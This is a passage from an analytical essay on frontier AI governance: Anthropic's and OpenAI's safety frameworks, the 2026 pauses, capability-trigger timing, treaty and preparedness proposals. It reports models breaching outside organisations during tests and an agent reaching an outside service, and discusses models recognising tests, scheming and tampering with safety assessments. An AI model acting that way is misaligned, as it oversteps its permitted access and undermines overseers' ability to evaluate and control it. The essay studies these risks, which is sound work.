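Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused until it had such security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

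Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, also argued that staff were under enormous pressure to find that no model had crossed a high threshold, because finding that one had would force the company to stop work. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable judgments. He also doubted that anyone could describe in advance when it would be wise for one company to pause alone. He expected that if Anthropic stopped while the evidence was ambiguous, it would look alarmist and its rivals would benefit.

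The argument about incentives is serious. When Silicon Valley Bank failed its tests, it changed their assumptions, and it had much less at stake in each test than a company that would have to halt its main business. But the same argument supports keeping the penalty and having someone outside the company make the judgment. Anthropic answers that hardly any outside organisations are yet equipped to make such judgments, and they would also face the ambiguous evidence.

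### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened the pledge in stages. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. This nearly unconditional pledge lasted 13 months. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, although Anthropic promised in that case to press the American government for regulation. Version 3.0 removed the general pledge.

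The remaining commitment is in an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It applies only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will count a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause.

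| Situation with a highly capable model | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

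Anthropic does not promise any delay for less capable models. It remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it stated explicitly in version 3.1 after readers asked for clarification, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The third row describes the situation that most worries people who fear a race. If two companies were level with each other, had both adopted these commitments and could not verify each other's safeguards, neither would have to slow down. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

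Anthropic still makes some commitments that do not depend on competitors. It promises to maintain protections at least as strong as level 3 against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals. It now presents many of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends security strong enough to stop most state attackers for models that could help a well-funded team design a new kind of biological weapon, but promises only level 3 protection for its own models.

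### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because it dropped the pledge, but later viewed it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, if the company had kept the pledge and then relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They preferred an honest admission, and valued the new reports because they also cover some models the company uses only internally.

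Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the published reports. When they wrote, the company had to obtain an outside review only if a model was highly capable and the public report left out important information. Since April 2026 it must also obtain one whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the pledge was binding, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

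Karnofsky expects ambitious but achievable goals to motivate a company better than impossible ones. There is one encouraging example so far. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of developing an internal method that could bypass its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. It finished in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But the company had chosen a goal it thought it could reach, and it judged the result itself.

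The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes that other companies will copy its safety practices, which it calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz thinks even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and that by staying at the frontier Anthropic also encourages others to build it. Whether he is right depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which cannot be settled by revising the policy.

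### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also first published in 2023, set four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) for each of four categories, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Karnofsky, the original rules allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

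The words "after safeguards" mean that OpenAI can release a model with critical capabilities if it can argue that its protections have reduced the risk. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, so its framework depends on self-assessment much as Anthropic's does.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a slowdown on 18 August and gave two reasons. The first was the July incident in which its models broke into another company during a test. The second was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Heath's summary of the reasons in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) mentions only the incident.

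OpenAI later said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level and began a limited release two days later. The threshold therefore led to extra protection but only a short delay in releasing the model.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The breaches were probably the reason. The scaling policy could not have required the halt, because none of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks.

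OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later said the suspension had hurt the company competitively. They cited it as an example of having to choose caution without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a TechCrunch report, links the suspension to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached an outside service during training. In early December it was still unclear whether the suspension had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

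Anthropic slowed down again on 30 November. It postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, paused the general release of new frontier models, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company called the training delay proactive and denied that a safety problem had caused it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

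| Company and month | What it stopped | Written threshold? | Incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training | No | Probably |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | None cited | Yes |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of the next model and general release of new ones | None cited | No, according to Anthropic |

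When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Events since then mostly support him. Both companies slowed down, but only OpenAI's August decision was based even partly on a written threshold. In that case OpenAI did what Karnofsky's buffer would require and acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for proof.

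Incidents worked as triggers in 2026 because they were small compared with the catastrophes these policies are meant to prevent. A company that relies on incidents to trigger action assumes that a minor failure will come before a disastrous one.

### When to start if capability grows exponentially

The rule for the Thames subtracts the expected rise during the lead time from the threshold. AI capability has tended to grow by a roughly constant percentage, so the trigger has to be a fraction of the dangerous level. If the measured capability doubles every $d$ months, the safeguards take $L$ months and the dangerous level is $T$, work must start at

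$x^* = T \times 2^{-L/d}$.

Suppose the safeguards take 12 months. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times while the company prepares, so the trigger is one eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger is about 30% of that level.

Both rates are close to published estimates. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. The table gives the trigger as a share of the dangerous level.

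| Doubling time | Safeguards take 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 89 days | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

A company that underestimates how fast capability grows can finish its safeguards far too late. If it sets the trigger at 30% of the dangerous level and capability then doubles every four months, the model reaches that level after about seven months. The safeguards are ready five months later, when the model is at 2.4 times the dangerous level. Overestimating the rate is less serious. If the trigger is one eighth of the dangerous level and capability doubles every seven months, the safeguards are ready nine months early.

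Infrequent testing adds to the lead time, as it does on the Thames. A company that tests only every six months should plan for 18 months instead of 12. If capability doubles every four months, this lowers the trigger from 12.5% to about 4%.

Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was a trigger of this kind. Its current policy illustrates the pace of progress with a hypothetical threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together increase effective compute ninefold. If that happened every year, a sixfold increase would take about ten months. The buffer would have given the company that long to prepare, if its tests had been able to measure it.

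The current threshold for automated research may give much less warning. Anthropic will consider it met if it observes, or expects, a doubling in the rate of progress. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month doubling time becomes two months, and work on safeguards that take a year would have to start at 1/64 of the dangerous level. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

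### When the measure is unreliable

The timing rule assumes that testers can measure the indicator accurately. If a test makes a model look half as capable as it is, the company loses one doubling time of warning, which is four months at current estimates. Testers can easily underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions or withhold tools that real users would have. They can also overestimate a model if it has memorised the answers to a test.

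Even METR's measure has a limited range. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent results by up to 20%, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can complete a project that takes a person 160 hours, and that preparing for this takes 12 months. Preparation would then have to start when models reach 20 hours if capability doubles every four months, or about 49 hours if it doubles every seven. The test could not reliably show that a model had passed either threshold. It is also not known whether the danger rises in step with the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

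Altman and Brockman have proposed basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies would find it hard to compare their scores and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its score stayed the same. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

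A company can respond to an unreliable test by acting as soon as it can no longer rule out the capability being tested, as Anthropic did in May 2025. This is sensible when the response is affordable safeguards, because a false alarm then does little harm. It is much harder to sustain when the response is a pause, which is largely why the zone of ambiguity was so damaging to Anthropic's pledge.

A trigger may be useless for safeguards that take years to build. If security against state attackers takes two years and capability doubles every four months, work should start when models are at 1.6% of the dangerous level, and no existing test could identify that point. Karnofsky notes that strong security for model weights would help against many threats, including some nobody has thought of yet. A company that expects to need it therefore has good reason to start without waiting for a test result.

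## What governments could do about AI risk before it can be measured

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind it, and no company can change that situation alone. A government can bind every company in its territory at once, but it has to act on the same poor evidence, and its mistakes affect everyone. Some people want governments to stop the most dangerous work now, while others want them to prepare to act later. A growing number of people in the industry want development to slow down.

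### A treaty to halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a treaty that would let people keep using existing AI but limit how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train new models.

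| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than $10^{22}$ | No restriction |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the upper limit would allow, so developers could no longer train models on the scale of some that already exist. Inspectors would also locate the world's specialised AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

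Limits on computing would not stay effective on their own, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. After four years of research, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$, close to the level below which monitoring ends. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

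They oppose waiting for clearer evidence because nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. Once developers have trained such a model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Meanwhile, AI chips spread and become harder to track. In the terms used for the Thames, the option of a verifiable halt may expire.

Neither superpower could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that a worldwide halt would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks during inspections and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. No government currently has the political will to agree to such a halt.

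Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. This relies on survey estimates, which have the weaknesses described earlier, and leaves out how much the treaty would lower the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt forgoes benefits worth 100 and that extinction would be a loss of 4,000. The halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 100/4,000, or 2.5 percentage points. A treaty that several countries evade might not do so, even if the risk starts at 10%.

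### When removing the worst case makes sense

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, can justify precaution without the 10%. Sunstein traces this defence to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above what the rule guarantees, and can hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, who applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic. He imagined choosing between an option that might pay $100 or get you shot and one that might pay $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second.

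Economists have objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser knows the probabilities, when maximin is meant for cases where they are unknown. The condition about gains worries him more. If removing the worst case costs almost nothing, nobody needs a theory to recommend it, and if it costs a lot, the condition fails. He thinks maximin has serious problems when following it would impose high costs and risks, forgo large benefits, or create new risks of unknown probability. A society that paid to remove every conceivable catastrophe might also have no money left for a very bad but less extreme disaster that was 90% likely.

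The treaty meets some of these conditions, since the probability of extinction is unknown and the outcome is clearly unacceptable. But Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Supporters can reply that the loss would be smaller than under a complete ban, since people would keep today's models and the treaty exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The treaty would also create a new risk of war, since its members could respond to failed sanctions by disrupting a forbidden project inside a nuclear-armed country.

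Maximin, which compares options only by their worst cases, cannot favour the treaty if the treaty might fail. Scher and colleagues accept that a secret project could still build superintelligence, so the worst case is extinction with or without the treaty. Supporters therefore have to argue that the treaty would make extinction less likely, which is a claim about probability even though it doesn't require an exact figure.

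Sunstein nevertheless ends up close to the precautionary side. If the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he accepts that society may then take too many precautions. This leaves open whether waiting is imprudent in the case of AI.

### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build up their ability to regulate later. Winter and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They make four assumptions:

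- There is a real possibility that developers will create transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
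- Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Companies would report test results and security measures to the government. Governments would protect whistleblowers, fund their own testing, set security standards and hire more experts. Several of these measures are also on the joint list from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. The measures would burden companies very little. Winter and Bullock write that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

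They also want agencies rather than legislators to define which models the rules cover, because agencies can update a definition faster. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1.

The best argument for this strategy is that it shortens the lead time, and this argument does not require a probability of catastrophe. If capability doubles every four months, then by the timing rule used for company thresholds, a government that cuts its lead time from 24 months to six can wait to start work until capability reaches 35% of the dangerous level, instead of 1.6%.

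Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. This expected-value calculation leaves out the size of the effect. For a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success to be worth a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. Suppose instead that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that a successful programme would lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points. Success would then be worth $10 billion, and the programme's expected value would be $500 million, half its cost.

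The 5% is no better supported than the estimates of extinction, and the same reasoning could justify the treaty if the treaty had a 5% chance of preventing extinction. Winter and Bullock avoid this conclusion by treating lost innovation as a much more serious loss than public money, because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit this is a rough heuristic, and someone who gave more weight to catastrophe could use the same calculation to defend a ban.

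A break-even argument supports moderate spending better than very large spending. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability by one in 100,000. People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree that competent inspectors would achieve that. A $1 trillion programme would have to lower the probability by one percentage point, which is much harder to believe.

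The strategy also depends on clear signs of danger arriving in time. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a trigger is met, but do not propose particular triggers. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that officials could have plenty of information and still disagree about whether to act. Some options may disappear while governments prepare. A government that wanted to keep a verifiable halt possible would have to start tracking chips now, which Winter and Bullock do not propose.

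They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. But they acknowledge that losing control of a superintelligent system would above all require quick executive action, so their plan would leave governments least prepared for the crisis in which speed matters most. In a shorter restatement, Bullock (2026) accepts that supporters of strict regulation will think the strategy does not go far enough, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo.

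### Planning responses instead of predicting crises

Governments also need to be able to act on the information they collect. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying responses that would be useful in many different crises, without estimating how likely each crisis is. It cites British pandemic planning as a warning. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms and proved ineffective against COVID-19.

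Planners using the method first collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. In each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the outcome, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder to fill the list with variations on one threat, as happened in an earlier American planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

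For every scenario, raters then consider a list of government capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use. They judge whether each capability applies, whether the government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it might do to third parties. Planners can apply several decision rules to these ratings, such as counting the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, or looking only at the most severe scenarios.

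In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing deployed systems ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. Governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance.

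Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time. Building capabilities one by one may therefore add little protection until nearly all are in place.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, at most two for each capability, and they do not put much weight on the ranking. They also acknowledge that the mix of scenarios implicitly weights the ranking, the same difficulty that arose on the Colorado. But a government does not need a ranking to follow their cheapest recommendation, to decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. The method does not include triggers, so planners can use it to decide what to have ready but not when to start building the expensive parts.

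### Slowing down

In September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position. Neither promise limited the pace of AI development.

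The timing rule that supports preparation also supports slowing AI development. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, a government could wait until capability reached 35% of the dangerous level, instead of 12.5%, to start work on a safeguard that takes 12 months. Cutting the time needed for the safeguard to six months would have the same effect, so a government that prepares well needs less of a slowdown.

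President Donald Trump rejected the idea, vowing that month never to "stifle" AI and saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Winter and Bullock warn that if democracies restrict AI while research continues in authoritarian states, the long-term risk may not fall. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to a coordinated slowdown that includes China.

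Economists have studied a related question, which is how quickly to adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If the damage would exceed the new technology's output, a sector should switch once

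$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\dfrac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \dfrac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$.

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector, and $\delta$ measures the damage it would do. On the right, $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and $\eta$ is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the total value the sector would lose, with future losses discounted at rate $\rho$ while the old and new technologies improve at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$.

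In their example, society initially puts the probability of a disaster at 20% and expects that, if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society should therefore adopt the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up adoption later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

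If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Under the formula, the first sectors should switch after about nine years instead of 18, but the rest should follow more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when potential damages are large, because when they are small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

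In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage they might do to others. The two economists suggest taxing its use, ideally at a different rate in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman's 20% is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, so the model still depends on an estimated probability. The general case for gradual adoption is more credible than the figures of 40 or 60 years, but it too depends on how people learn. The model assumes that people learn equally fast however widely they use the technology, and that a year without disaster is equally reassuring whatever the technology can do. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, years of safe experience with weaker systems provide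 little evidence about stronger ones. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early use teaches people about the dangers, experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile.

The model also covers only the use of AI, not its development. In the model, the new technology keeps improving even if nobody adopts it, whereas AI companies rely on customers and investors to pay for their research. A restriction on use would not have prevented the July break-in by OpenAI's models, which happened during a test. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of critical systems more strongly than it supports slowing down training.

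### What the law requires now

Existing laws on the most capable models mostly follow the logic of preparation, because they require companies to provide information and impose few limits.

| Law | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Under its code of practice, a safety framework and a report on each model, some of which go to the regulator | Duties began in August 2025 |
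| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; do not punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety protocol | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Winter and Bullock note that the state laws essentially require companies to publish documents they were already producing voluntarily. The European code requires more detail and invokes the precautionary principle, but in a version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate. None of the three laws names a capability at which a company must stop development.

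The EU has postponed other parts of its AI Act. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. Mengesha and colleagues say the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies from 2 August 2026. But that duty concerns high-risk systems, so the postponement probably limits its effect for now.

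The US federal government has moved away from mandatory reporting. It abandoned the rule proposed under Biden after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In 2025 Congress considered barring the states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. In September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally binding, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

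Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws rely on an agency that can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. Even a clear warning may not give the government a legal basis to intervene. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They thought a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

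## How frontier AI differs from climate and finance

Many proposals for governing AI borrow methods from older fields. AI companies' capability thresholds work like the triggers in the Thames flood plan, and Carpenter and colleagues took their loss formula from insurance. How well these methods work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles the risks they were designed for.

| Feature | Climate change | Bank failures | Frontier AI |
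|---|---|---|---|
| Tested causal model | For warming, but not for extreme damage | Partly | For some trends in capability |
| Records of past losses | Many local disasters, no global one | Many losses, few crises | Small incidents |
| Harmful events can be listed | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Reacts to being measured | Emitters do, the atmosphere doesn't | Banks do | Companies do, and models may |
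| Who holds the information | Mostly public | Banks, but regulators can demand it | Mostly the companies |
| Speed of change against lead time | Decades against decades | Days, but with powers ready | Months against months or years |
| Reversibility | Very low | Fairly high, at a cost | High until copies spread |
| Benefits forgone through caution | Falling as clean energy gets cheaper | Some lending | Possibly enormous |

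### Models, records and lists

Climate scientists have tested their models of warming against past temperatures, and bank regulators can test models of loan losses against defaults going back to 1920. Nobody has checked the influential models of AI progress as thoroughly. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge these models' assumptions and compare their predictions with events, as researchers already do with climate and economic models. However, AI performance has tended to improve predictably with computing power, which gives forecasters one relationship to build on.

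AI differs less from climate when it comes to the worst outcomes. Climate models predict warming reliably, but not the damage that extreme warming would cause. Similarly, a developer can extrapolate a model's test scores but has no tested way to convert them into an estimate of deaths. The AI projections are also less stable than the climate ones, because capability has been doubling much faster since 2024.

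Neither AI nor climate change has a record of a global catastrophe. But climate planners can use physics to model a more severe version of a past storm, while no known law connects small AI incidents with a large one.

AI researchers have the advantage that they can rerun the same system, while nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis with different rules. If a model doesn't escape in 300 independent reruns of an incident, that is good evidence that its escape rate in that situation is below about 1%. This evidence covers only that situation and assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not researchers are watching.

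Carpenter and colleagues think the biggest difference is that nobody can list everything AI might do. Doctors, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so a drug regulator mainly has to find out how often a new drug causes it.

This is a difference of degree. The climate may have tipping points that nobody has identified, and a complete list of known dangers would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because rising interest rates were a familiar danger that the main stress tests left out. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count side effects. AI researchers could build similar systems, though they probably have less time.

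### What reacts to measurement, and who holds the results

Gaming a measure is an old problem. AI companies can train their models to do well on a test, much as banks chose assets that looked safe under the capital rules. In climate policy, governments and companies respond to how others count their emissions, although the atmosphere doesn't respond to being measured.

Unlike the loans in a bank's stress test, which can't react even though the bank's managers can, a frontier AI system may recognise that it is being tested. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined a safety argument for an AI coding agent. (Stephen Barrett is not the Barrett of the climate games.) They rated the possibility that the agent would recognise a test as a serious weakness in the parts of the argument that relied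 on the model being unable to cause harm. It did not affect the parts that relied on outside controls, such as monitoring the agent's code. They also warn that an agent inside a company could tamper with the safety assessment, for instance by making it too complicated for the person in charge to follow.

Much of the important information about AI stays inside the companies that develop it. In climate, by contrast, outsiders can read a tide gauge, and in finance the Federal Reserve can demand a bank's loan data. Sarma and colleagues think that if outsiders used indirect signs to estimate how far AI had automated AI research, their estimates would be far less reliable than the companies' own.

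Even a published safety assessment may not help a customer. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), but the argument covered use within Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not get. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the fictional robotics company in their study wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

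Secrecy isn't unique to AI either, since regulators know much less about private lending than about banks. This difference comes mostly from the law, so governments could reduce it by requiring disclosure. But no law can supply the missing model of how AI causes harm.

### Speed and reversibility

At its recent pace, the sea would rise about 11 cm during the 30 years it may take to build a new Thames barrier, while AI capability could grow eightfold in the year it might take to build a safeguard. A financial crisis can move even faster. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within two days, and regulators could close it in time because they already had the power to do so. A government can cope with a fast crisis if it has already done the slow work of preparing for it, but most of that work remains undone for AI.

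AI is easier to undo than climate change, at least at first. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, while machines can so far remove very little carbon dioxide from the air. But once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Withdrawing a coding agent also leaves the code it wrote in products that customers have already bought. Strong security for model weights therefore has an option value, like leaving the riverside site empty, because it preserves the ability to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

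### What caution might cost

Stricter capital rules may reduce bank lending, but a long halt to AI could mean giving up new medicines and much faster economic growth. Giving up fossil fuels also once seemed a large sacrifice, but it shrank as alternatives became cheaper. A pause in AI development would delay some benefits without losing them. How much people lose through caution therefore depends on how long the caution lasts as well as on how good the technology is.

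People who agree about the benefits of AI can still disagree about how much danger those benefits justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Its results are extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk.

An invented example shows why. Give extinction a value of 0 and life today a value of 5, and let $C$ be consumption relative to today's. If people have low risk aversion, let the value of life be $v(C) = 5 + \ln C$. If they have higher risk aversion, let it be $v(C) = 6 - 1/C$, which can never exceed 6. The highest risk of extinction worth accepting is

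$p = 1 - \dfrac{5}{v(C)}$.

This is 32% with low risk aversion and 15% with higher risk aversion if consumption rises tenfold, and 73% and 17% if it rises a millionfold. Better forecasts of AI would not settle which figure is right, because the difference comes from how much people value becoming very rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety research, even under assumptions that make large gains in consumption very attractive.

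### Robust Decision Making without a trusted model

On the Colorado, RDM relied on a trusted model of the rivers and reservoirs. RAND also uses the method for energy and coastal planning, where analysts have comparable models. For AI, people have mostly published proposals.

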